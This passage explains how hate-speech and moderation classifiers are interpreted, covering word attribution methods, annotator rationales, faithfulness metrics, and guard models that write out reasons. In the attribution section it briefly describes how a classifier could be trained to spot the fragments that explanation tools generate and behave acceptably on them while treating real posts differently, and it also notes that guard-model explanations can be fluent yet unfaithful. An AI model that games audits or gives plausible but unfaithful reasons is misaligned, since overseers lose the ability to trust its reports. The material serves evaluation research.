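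*HatePrototypes* (2025) classifies a post by its similarity to a prototype of each class, built from as few as 50 examples. This substantially improved performance on unfamiliar data. But the prototypes come from a language model's internal representations, so a person cannot look at one and judge whether the comparison is fair. By contrast, the prototypes in an image classifier that Rudin describes are visible parts of training photographs, such as a sparrow's head.

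### Four ways to give each word a score

A fine-tuned text classifier has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's effect on the score depends on the other words. Attribution methods still give each word a number for its contribution to the score. Most of them change the input and record how the score changes.

Take the sentence "Greens are vermin" from the HateDay guidelines, and suppose that a classifier gives these invented scores when someone deletes one or both of the important words:

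| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| are | 0.1 |
| are vermin | 0.3 |
| Greens are | 0.2 |
| Greens are vermin | 0.9 |

The simplest method is to remove one word and measure the drop in the score:

attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing "vermin" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so its attribution is 0.7. Removing only "Greens" instead lowers the score to 0.3, so its attribution is 0.6. The two attributions add up to 1.3, although the two words together raised the score by only 0.8.

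LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The program creates many variants of the post by deleting random words, and the classifier scores each variant. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

Here z is a variant, zᵢ is 1 if the variant keeps word i and 0 otherwise, and π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original. LIME uses the fitted weights as the attributions, and usually includes a penalty in the fit to keep them small or few.

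With only two words to delete, there are four variants. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives 0.45 for "vermin" and 0.35 for "Greens". If the original has a weight of 1, the variants missing one word each have a weight of 0.5, and the variant missing both has a weight of 0.25, the attributions are 0.53 and 0.43. As the weight of the variant missing both words approaches zero, the attributions approach 0.7 and 0.6, the same as for removal. Someone has to choose the weights, and the classifier's behaviour does not determine which choice is right.

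Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start with neither word and add them one at a time. If "vermin" comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2, and "Greens" then adds 0.6. If "Greens" comes first, it adds 0.1 and "vermin" then adds 0.7. The Shapley value of a word is its average gain over all possible orders:

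- "vermin": (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45
- "Greens": (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35

These sum to 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A 20-word post has about a million combinations of words, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of them. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for doing this. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model like LIME's but chooses the weights so that the result approximates Shapley values.

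Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of the model. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, so a program can start from a baseline x′, often all zeros, and move towards the actual input x in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

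IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers that represent it. As with Shapley values, the attributions of all words add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

In a simpler version of the example, the numbers v and g represent "vermin" and "Greens", and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function 0.1 + 0.2v + 0.1g + 0.5vg produces all four scores in the table, and integrated gradients attributes 0.45 to "vermin" and 0.35 to "Greens". The function 0.1 + 0.2v + 0.1g + 0.5v²g produces the same four scores, but the attributions are 0.53 and 0.27. They differ only because the functions differ at intermediate values, such as v = 0.5, which don't correspond to any text a user could type.

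### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement in the example comes from the interaction between the words. On its own, "vermin" adds 0.2 and "Greens" adds 0.1. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are present, because the hate lies in calling a group vermin. Removal counts the whole 0.5 for each word, so its total is 0.5 too high. The Shapley value splits the 0.5 equally between the two words, which is a convention. A single number per word cannot show that the words depend on each other.

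Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Replacing "vermin" with a mask symbol, a neutral noun or nothing may change the score by different amounts, and so give the word three different attributions. Even in a linear model, the contribution wᵢxᵢ measures the effect relative to a value of zero, which makes sense for a word count but not for a claimant's age.

Deleting words can also produce unnatural inputs. "Greens are" is not a sentence, and the classifier may have seen little like it in training, so its score of 0.2 may be partly due to the broken grammar. Methods that delete many words at once depend heavily on such fragments. A developer could exploit this by training a model to detect the fragments and behave acceptably on them, while treating real posts differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier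 work showing that LIME and SHAP are open to attacks of this kind.

Krishna and colleagues measured how often attribution methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, so the researchers built their measures around these. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

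feature agreement = |top k of explanation A ∩ top k of explanation B| / k

One study compared six scoring methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, images and text. The text model was an older type of neural network that sorted news articles by topic, not by whether they were harmful. For each text, the study compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text's length. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank.

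That measure is strict. Two lists of the same words have zero agreement if one method moves the last word to the top, because every other word shifts down a place. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for two closely related gradient methods, while two random lists would share about a quarter of their words. The methods were therefore detecting something in common, but a moderator who saw only the top few words could get quite different impressions from different tools.

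The explanation methods disagreed more on text than on tables, perhaps because text has more features. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on 95% of the top features when each feature was a large patch. So the size of the parts also matters, and scoring phrases instead of single words might give more consistent scores.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time, although its rankings on the news articles had agreed less with other methods' rankings than LIME's had.

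*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree more. This may help practitioners, but two methods can share a mistake, so their agreement does not establish faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects what determined the decision. Numerical tests of faithfulness have to compare attributions with the classifier's behaviour.

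### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some widely used methods cannot reliably show how the score would change if a feature changed. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the score minus the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

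Suppose, for example, that a fraud classifier looks only at payment size and gives a score of 0.1 for £0 and 0.9 for £500. With £0 as the baseline, every complete method assigns the £500 payment an attribution of 0.8. But the score may rise steadily past £500, or it may peak at 0.95 for £450 and be falling at £500. In the second case, a slightly larger payment would lower the score, despite the large positive attribution.

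The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the score behaves near an input, for example that it rises or that it falls with the feature. If the rule is treated as a detector of falling scores, its worst-case recall cannot exceed its worst-case false positive rate, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both.

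The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input. The proof extends to features with many separate values, but not to those with only a few.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, and linear models do not.
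- The user knows nothing else about the model, and the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set.

Because of the last assumption, SHAP could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting the direction of change and at finding which features the score was sensitive to. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

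None of these datasets contained text, and the theorem does not directly cover deleting a word, since a word is either present or absent. But a similar ambiguity arises when words are deleted. Suppose a second classifier gives 0.1 to "are", 0.55 to "are vermin", 0.45 to "Greens are" and 0.9 to the full sentence. Its Shapley values are the same as the earlier classifier's, 0.45 for "vermin" and 0.35 for "Greens". With a threshold of 0.5, deleting "Greens" clears the flag in the earlier classifier, where the score drops to 0.3, but not in the second, where it drops only to 0.55. A person told only the Shapley values could not know whether the flag depended on "Greens".

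Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For ten continuous features and a model whose score cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a small change matters, with no false alarms. Testing a word in a post often takes far fewer queries. An auditor can delete "Greens" and resubmit the post to see whether the classifier still flags it. The answer is exact for that edit but may not hold for others.

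### Two methods on a toxicity classifier

In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a classifier of harmful comments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in a single pass over 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 92%, because only 316 of the test comments were labelled toxic. The classifier found 196 of these, a recall of 62%. It also flagged 118 harmless comments, for a precision of 62%.

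Dhara and Sheth then examined individual decisions they considered representative. SHAP concentrated on explicit words, giving most of the attribution to the insults in comments that the classifier had correctly flagged. The classifier also wrongly flagged a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses", and the researchers attribute errors like this to isolated trigger words in political talk. Integrated gradients spread the attribution over more of the text. For one comment correctly labelled non-toxic, the highest-ranked pieces included "away", "war", "to" and "http", which would be little help to a moderator.

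Dhara and Sheth conclude that both methods reveal the classifier's trouble with indirect toxicity, where a comment insults someone without using an insulting word. Attributions were weak and scattered in the comments the classifier missed. But both methods' attributions must add up to the change in score from the baseline. When a toxic comment scores about as low as the baseline, weak attributions therefore largely reflect the low score and don't show what the classifier failed to detect.

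The case studies are qualitative. The paper does not state how many comments the researchers examined or which baseline they used for integrated gradients. It illustrates the two methods with different comments, so part of the contrast between concentrated and scattered attributions could come from the choice of examples. The researchers also did not measure faithfulness. To check the explanation for the false positives, they could have replaced the highlighted word in each of the 118 comments with a neutral one and counted how many comments were no longer flagged.

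## Evidence marked by people, and how explanations are scored

An attribution method produces numbers whether or not they are right, so researchers need ways to score them. They measure plausibility by comparing the words the method highlights with the words people marked as the reason for the label. They measure faithfulness by removing the highlighted words and checking how much the classifier's score changes. Developers also train classifiers on people's marks, hoping the classifiers will decide for the same reasons as people.

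### How annotators mark their reasons

Much of this work uses the dataset from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. The researchers found the posts by searching for words on lists of abusive terms. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that could justify the label. In "Greens are vermin", for example, an annotator might highlight "Greens" and "vermin". On average, annotators highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 words.

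The researchers tried to have the same person choose the label and mark the words that justified it, but this was not always possible, so some annotators were justifying someone else's label. The marks also concentrate on a few words. The three most common content words in the marks for hateful posts, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of those posts.

### Training a classifier on the marks

The training methods below use BERT's attention mechanism. Each of BERT's 12 layers updates the numbers that represent a word by mixing in information from the other words. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much each word contributes. Each layer has 12 units, called heads, that do this in parallel. The classifier computes its label from a special marker at the start of the text, so the marker's attention weights seem to show which words the label depends on.

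Ordinary training penalises only wrong labels. Training on rationales adds a penalty for attending to the wrong words:

L = L_label + λ × L_rationale

The constant λ sets how much the second penalty counts. To calculate it, Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' marks for each word, giving a value vᵢ between 0 and 1, and convert these values into target weights that add up to 1:

targetᵢ = exp(vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / τ)

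Suppose all three annotators mark "vermin", two mark "Greens" and nobody marks "are". With τ = 1, the targets are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. With τ = 0.2, they are about 0.84, 0.16 and 0.01, so a low τ concentrates the target on the words marked by the most annotators. The penalty, −Σ targetᵢ log aᵢ, is lowest when the attention weights aᵢ equal the targets. For normal posts, every word has the same target.

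Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, point out a weakness in this design. If annotators mark nearly every word of a hateful post, the target is almost even, just as it is for a harmless post. In their alternative, masked rationale prediction, half of the marks are hidden, and BERT first learns to predict them from the words and the remaining marks. It then trains on the labels alone, starting from the parameters it learned in the first stage.

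Supervised rational attention, which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, returns to a combined penalty. It sets rᵢ to 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave marks chose the word, and to 0 otherwise:

L_rationale = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

For "Greens are vermin", r is (1, 0, 1). Attention weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give a penalty of 0.46. The lowest possible penalty is 0.17, at (0.5, 0, 0.5), because the weights must add up to 1. The researchers set λ to 10 and applied the penalty to a single head, only for offensive and hateful posts that had marks.

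### Formulas for plausibility and faithfulness

Let M be the words that the explanation highlights and H the words that people marked. Token F1 is the F1 score for individual words, calculated from:

token precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

token recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Another common score starts from intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

IoU-F1 counts a highlighted passage as a match only if its IoU with a human-marked passage is above 0.5, then computes F1 from the matches. Suppose people marked four words and the explanation highlights five, including three of those four. The IoU is 3/6, exactly 0.5, so the passage does not match. If the five highlighted words included all four, the IoU would be 4/5 and the passage would match. IoU-F1 can therefore jump when the overlap improves only slightly.

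Two standard faithfulness scores use the classifier's probability for the label it originally predicted, written f:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without M)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(M only)

If a classifier gives 0.90 to the full text, 0.50 to the text without the highlighted words and 0.85 to those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the words lowered the score a lot. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. It is negative if the classifier gives a higher score to the highlighted words alone than to the full text.

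### More convincing without being more faithful

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the three training methods on HateXplain. The table also includes an ordinary BERT classifier from Mathew and colleagues. All the explanations use attention weights.

| Training | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
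| HateXplain's method | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised rational attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Supervised rational attention produced highlights much closer to people's than HateXplain's own training method did, raising IoU-F1 from 0.120 to 0.539. Sufficiency also improved, falling from 0.160 to −0.013, but accuracy hardly changed. Comprehensiveness hardly changed either, meaning that removing the highlighted words affected the classifier about as much as before. An explanation can therefore become more convincing without becoming more faithful on every measure.

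Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between their new variants may be due to chance. The results for the three original methods match those in the earlier papers. Eilertsen and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.019 for comprehensiveness, much larger than the difference between 0.424 and 0.417.

The two kinds of score can diverge, probably because supervised rational attention trains only one of BERT's 144 attention heads to match the marks. The label can still depend on information that passes through the other 143. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 10, IoU-F1 for the trained head rose from 0.019 to 0.537, while the classifier's macro F1 stayed about the same. This is consistent with the training changing the highlights much more than the decisions.

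Attention weights also don't show whether a word pushed the score up or down. In one post containing a reclaimed racial slur, the classifier put about 99% of this head's attention on the slur and correctly labelled the post normal. In another post, which compared refugees to rabid foxes, the head's attention moved to words that annotators had marked, but the classifier still wrongly labelled the post offensive instead of hateful.

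Rationales can improve a classifier's predictions even if they barely improve its highlights. With masked rationale prediction, Kim and colleagues raised macro F1 from 67.4 to 69.9. The classifier's score for ranking toxic posts that mention a targeted group above normal posts that don't rose from 75.7 to 85.4, where 100 is a perfect ranking. This score is an average over ten groups that gives extra weight to the worst results. IoU-F1 for the highlights rose by only about one point.

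### Results in Portuguese, Hindi and Telugu

Eilertsen and colleagues repeated their experiment on 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Their method had an IoU-F1 of 0.716, compared with 0.586 for LIME and 0.660 for SHAP on the same kind of model. Its comprehensiveness was only 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP. The LIME and SHAP results come from an earlier paper, so the tests may have differed. LIME and SHAP also have an advantage on comprehensiveness because they find important words by removing words.

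In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) had two experts add new marks to the same dataset, showing which words express moral judgements, for example about harm, fairness or loyalty. Training on these marks raised IoU-F1 by 0.074 and improved sufficiency by 0.023, but comprehensiveness fell by 0.020. The researchers interpret the lower comprehensiveness as a sign of more concise explanations. By the usual definition, it means that removing the highlighted words changed the model's prediction slightly less.

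There is also evidence that training on marks can improve both kinds of score. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, collected word-level marks for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. They trained the multilingual model XLM-R with and without the marks and used LIME to explain both versions:

| Language | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.514 → 0.549 | 0.647 → 0.740 | 0.309 → 0.138 |
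| Hindi | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.665 → 0.701 | 0.730 → 0.531 |
| English | 0.389 → 0.467 | 0.650 → 0.745 | 0.124 → 0.056 |

All three scores also improved in every language for a second model, MuRIL. These experiments used LIME, which tests the whole classifier, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues took their explanation from the attention head they had trained to match the human marks. The HateXplain results fit the idea that this difference matters. With LIME explanations, training on the marks raised comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500, even though token F1 fell from 0.468 to 0.452.

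The improvements may not all come from better explanations. Training on the marks also made the classifiers more accurate, and perhaps more confident. A score of 0.95 on the full text can fall further than a score of 0.60 when the highlighted words are removed, so a more confident classifier can have higher comprehensiveness even if its highlights are no better.

The complete X-MuTeST system adds two steps. After training on human marks, the classifier trains on word scores computed from its own outputs. Each score compares the output for the full text with the output for short phrases containing that word. The final explanation combines the classifier's top words with a list from Llama 3.1. This can improve overlap with human marks, but Llama's choices are not evidence of what determined the classifier's decision.

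Rehman and colleagues claim the highest explanation scores for Hindi, but their results do not support this on every measure. Llama alone had an IoU-F1 of 0.306, compared with 0.267 for the full system. Sufficiency was 0.477, much worse than the 0.211 they obtained with HateXplain's method and LIME. Comprehensiveness was high at 0.748, so the classifier relied heavily on the highlighted words, but it also needed other parts of the text.

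### Whether deleting words is a fair test

Deletion tests the classifier directly, without asking people what they find convincing. But as with attribution methods, the probability may fall because the sentence is broken rather than because the evidence is missing. Deleting the same number of random words for comparison would help separate these two causes.

Repetition creates a different problem, because an explanation can score low on comprehensiveness even when it highlights a word the classifier responded to. Suppose a post contains two slurs, and either one alone is sufficient for the classifier to give the post a probability of 0.90. An explanation that highlights only one of them will have a comprehensiveness of about zero, because the other slur keeps the probability high when the highlighted one is removed.

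The number of highlighted words also affects sufficiency. An explanation that highlights the entire post has a sufficiency of exactly zero, which is a good score even though the explanation is useless. To avoid this, Mathew and colleagues use the top five words for every post. Rehman and colleagues also use five, but their Telugu posts average only 6.5 words. Where the model treats each word as a single unit, five words make up most of an average post, so low sufficiency is easy to achieve.

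Muscato and colleagues also tried a softer test that, instead of deleting words, shrinks the numbers that represent them in proportion to their attention weights. On HateXplain, supervised rational attention had better sufficiency than masked rationale prediction when words were deleted (−0.013 against 0.067), but worse sufficiency under the softer test (0.283 against 0.145). Across about ten model variants, the two versions of sufficiency correlated at −0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese. That is too few variants to establish a negative relationship, but the results don't support treating the tests as interchangeable.

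Even a perfect result would not show whether the classifier's reasons were good. If a classifier flags every post containing "football", an explanation that highlights "football" is faithful, and it will do well on both deletion tests if the word appears only once in the post.

### When people mark different words

Plausibility scores assume there is a correct set of words to compare with. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report annotator agreement of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average IoU between annotators' marks was 0.35. Since a match requires more than 0.5, many annotators' marks would not match if another annotator's marks were the standard.

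For one post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose the label "hateful" and the third chose "offensive". Only the third annotator marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", so a majority vote drops those words. A model trained on majority marks highlighted exactly the six words that remained. Its IoU was 1 with the majority but 0.56 with the third annotator. Another model, trained on the full range of labels and marks, highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. Its IoU was 0.67 with the majority and 0.89 with the third annotator. It also gave "offensive" the highest probability, although the majority had chosen "hateful".

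Disagreement affects measured accuracy too. Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 posts, about a sixth of the test set, because they considered the labels inconsistent. Macro F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. They had found these posts by examining the model's predictions, so removing them was likely to raise the score. They acknowledge that some of the labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

One response is to train annotators until they agree. Rehman and colleagues began with agreement of 61% to 80%. After further guidance and another round of marking, overall agreement was between 0.81 and 0.85 on a scale that corrects for chance. Training gives developers a more consistent target and makes sense when annotators have misunderstood the instructions. But it can remove real differences of opinion, and agreement after coaching does not prove that the chosen words are the only reasonable ones.

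Muscato and colleagues instead keep the disagreement by weighting each word according to how many annotators marked it. This often improved plausibility in English, but on the Portuguese comments, training on the majority's marks still gave the highest IoU-F1. Puzzlingly, an English model trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU-F1 of all, 0.557, with a lower accuracy of 0.659. If those words came from anywhere in the post, the high score would cast doubt on the measure, but it is unclear from the paper where they came from.

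The problem remains when people rate explanations. In the same study, five people rated 40 explanations from 1 to 5, and their agreement was low. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The raters also scored faithfulness by judging whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. They saw only the text, the label and the highlights, so they had to guess how the classifier would respond.

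## Classifiers that write out their reasons

A guard model can explain its label in sentences. Where an attribution method highlights "Greens" and "vermin", a guard model might write that the post compares a political group to pests and that the policy forbids dehumanising language. A moderator needs no training to read this, and the author of the post can dispute each claim. But the model generates these sentences like any other text, so they can be fluent and relevant yet have little to do with what determined the label.

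### From a policy and a message to a label

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, adds one of the likely tokens and repeats this. For a guard model, the text contains a policy and an interaction. Its developers train or prompt it to continue with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score.

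*CourtGuard* (2026) describes such a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model whose parameters OpenAI has published. One message sets how much the model should reason, another contains the policy, and a third contains a user's request and the chatbot's response. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its label in another, so software can act on the label alone.

Suppose rule 4 of a policy forbids help with tracking people without their consent, and a user asks a chatbot how to hide a GPS tracker in his ex-wife's car. The guard model might write "The user wants to track someone secretly, so rule 4 applies" in the reasoning channel and "unsafe" in the other channel.

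### Policies supplied at run time

The model gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the developer puts in the prompt (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples has to be retrained when the policy changes. A gaming forum, for example, can paste in a rule about posts that discuss cheating and reword it the next day without retraining the model.

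This makes the rule itself easy to audit. An auditor can read the exact wording, delete rule 4, run the same messages again and count how many labels change. If the model still flags the tracker request, the label depends on another rule or on ideas of harm the model learned in training. Because the model's parameters are public, outsiders can run this test on their own computers if the platform gives them its policy. They also need dated copies of the policy, since an operator can now change it in minutes.

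OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of how accurately the models apply policies. The models applied several policies to each text and had to get every one right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. The test is strict enough that, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about the same as the larger model. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

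OpenAI did not train the reasoning text directly, and warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. An auditor can catch some of these errors by checking every rule the model cites against the policy itself.

Public benchmarks rarely test whether a model follows a changed policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that they typically use a single fixed set of harmful categories. One exception for text is *SafePro* (2026), which tests whether models recognise unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Given a policy written for the task, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did much better than Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed categories. General language models prompted to act as judges did much better than either.

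### Written rules or past decisions

An operator can convey a policy to a model by stating its rules or by showing the model earlier decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. The written version had 177 rules in about 3,000 words, covering the definition of each label, the principles behind the labels and detailed instructions for applying them. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers took the detailed instructions from an outside moderation service that Bluesky uses. The other version showed the model ten posts that Bluesky had moderated for each label, plus ten safe posts.

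Detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with examples. The published rates are consistent with a test containing only 24 harmful posts, where the model found 16 with either method and wrongly flagged 13 posts with rules and 14 with examples. The difference in F1 may therefore be due to a single wrongly flagged post.

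The choice mattered more for Gemma 4, an open-weight model. Examples raised its recall from 0.67 to 0.92 but lowered its precision from 0.42 to 0.31. They also made it about 6.5 times slower, because each query included many extra images.

Written rules are easier to audit than examples, because with examples the auditor has to guess which feature of a past decision the model generalised from. The examples can also pass on the mistakes in Bluesky's own moderation.

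But models can interpret the same rules differently. Majumdar and colleagues had Gemma 4 and another open-weight model, Qwen3.5, cite the parts of the policy that supported their labels. The models cited similar rules when their labels matched and quite different ones when their labels differed. For one crude insult about Christ, Gemma 4 chose "intolerance" and Qwen3.5 chose "rude". Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision when the labels differed, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.27. Even a written reason that applies a real rule sensibly can be one of several defensible readings of the policy.

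Specialised guard models did poorly on the random posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Training on one fixed set of categories may have made Llama Guard 4 less able to follow other policies. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shieldstral, which was trained to accept different policies, also did poorly, flagging 34% of the random posts.

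### Four orders of work

A guard model can return only a label, or it can write a reason before or after the label. It can also do extra computation without producing text, and another model can write the explanation.

The order limits what a reason can tell an auditor. Let C be the policy, x the interaction, r the reason and y the label. If the reason comes first, the probability of a particular reason and label is

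P(r, y | C, x) = P(r | C, x) × P(y | C, x, r)

If the label comes first, it is

P(y, r | C, x) = P(y | C, x) × P(r | C, x, y)

In the second formula, the probability of the label does not depend on r, so a reason written after the label cannot have influenced it, although the reason may still correctly describe what caused the label. In the first formula, the label can depend on the reason but does not have to.

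*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and speed of all four designs. These results are for models with about 8 billion parameters. Mean F1 is the average of the F1 scores on three tasks: recognising harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses.

| Order | Model | Mean F1 | Time to label | Extra time for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 84.50 | 64 ms | – |
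| Reason, then label | GuardReasoner | 83.95 | 792 ms | none |
| Label, then reason | ThinkGuard | 78.55 | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| Hidden reasoning | RealGuard | 84.91 | 57 ms | 245 ms |

GuardReasoner, released in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. It was trained first on written reasons followed by labels, and then to prefer outputs with the correct label. Each decision takes 792 milliseconds, most of which is spent writing about 269 tokens of reasoning.

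The models differ in training data and base model, so the table does not isolate the effect of the order. ThinkGuard's mean is low mostly because it recognises refusals poorly. Qwen3Guard's score falls to 82.82 under a stricter mapping of its labels to safe and unsafe. Still, a model that gives no reasons came within half a point of the best result.

### RealGuard and its audit decoder

RealGuard is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the time it takes to write the reasoning out. After each step, an ordinary language model turns its hidden states (its internal numbers) into a token and feeds the token back in, whereas RealGuard feeds back the hidden states themselves. These can carry information to the next step, but nobody can read them.

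Liu and colleagues trained finished GuardReasoner models further on the same corpus, 127,544 interactions with written reasons for each of the three tasks. In the first stage, a hidden state replaces the reason about the request, while the model still learns to write the other two reasons and the labels. In the second, another hidden state replaces the reason about refusal. The third stage also removes the reason about the response, so the model learns from the labels alone. The penalty at each stage is the average of −log(probability) over the remaining reason text, a marker that ends the reasoning, and the labels. The first two stages each took two passes through the data, and the third took six.

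In use, the model computes the probability, after each hidden step, that the reasoning should end. It stops once this probability exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The 8B model averaged 1.61 steps.

The researchers tested RealGuard on nine public benchmarks with 13,474 examples in total. The 8B model's mean F1 was 0.96 points above GuardReasoner's, averaged over three training runs. Most of the gain came from harmful requests, where F1 rose from 80.98 to 82.82. F1 improved most on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and fell slightly on three other sets. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the 8B RealGuard scored 92.60 and GuardReasoner 93.64.

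A second, smaller model, the audit decoder, writes an explanation when someone requests one. It receives the text of the interaction, the hidden states and a code for the task. The decoder learned to reproduce the reasons in GuardReasoner's training data, which another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, had shortened to their essential sentences. The researchers prevented the decoder's training from altering the guard model, so adding explanations could not change the labels.

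Qwen3.5-27B then judged the explanations, rating 87.73% of the 8B model's and 86.45% of the 3B model's as acceptable. People who checked 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with it on acceptability in 94.8% of cases.

An explanation counted as acceptable if it was broadly consistent with the interaction and gave enough support for a judgement. Acceptability is therefore a kind of plausibility, not faithfulness. For comparison, the researchers trained a decoder on the interaction text alone. It had no access to the guard model's hidden states, and so no information about how the model had processed the interaction, yet 83.75% of its explanations were acceptable. Adding the hidden states raised that share by only three to four points.

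The researchers also measured whether a judge could recover the label from the explanation, but they compared the recovered label with the benchmark's label rather than RealGuard's. If RealGuard wrongly passes a harmful answer and the decoder explains why the answer is harmful, the explanation does well on this test even though it contradicts RealGuard's decision.

Liu and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and the chatbot says no. Digoxin is a heart medicine that can kill in an overdose. RealGuard labels the answer unharmful, and the decoder's explanation is that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". To a reviewer who did not know the drug, this explanation would make a dangerous mistake look justified.

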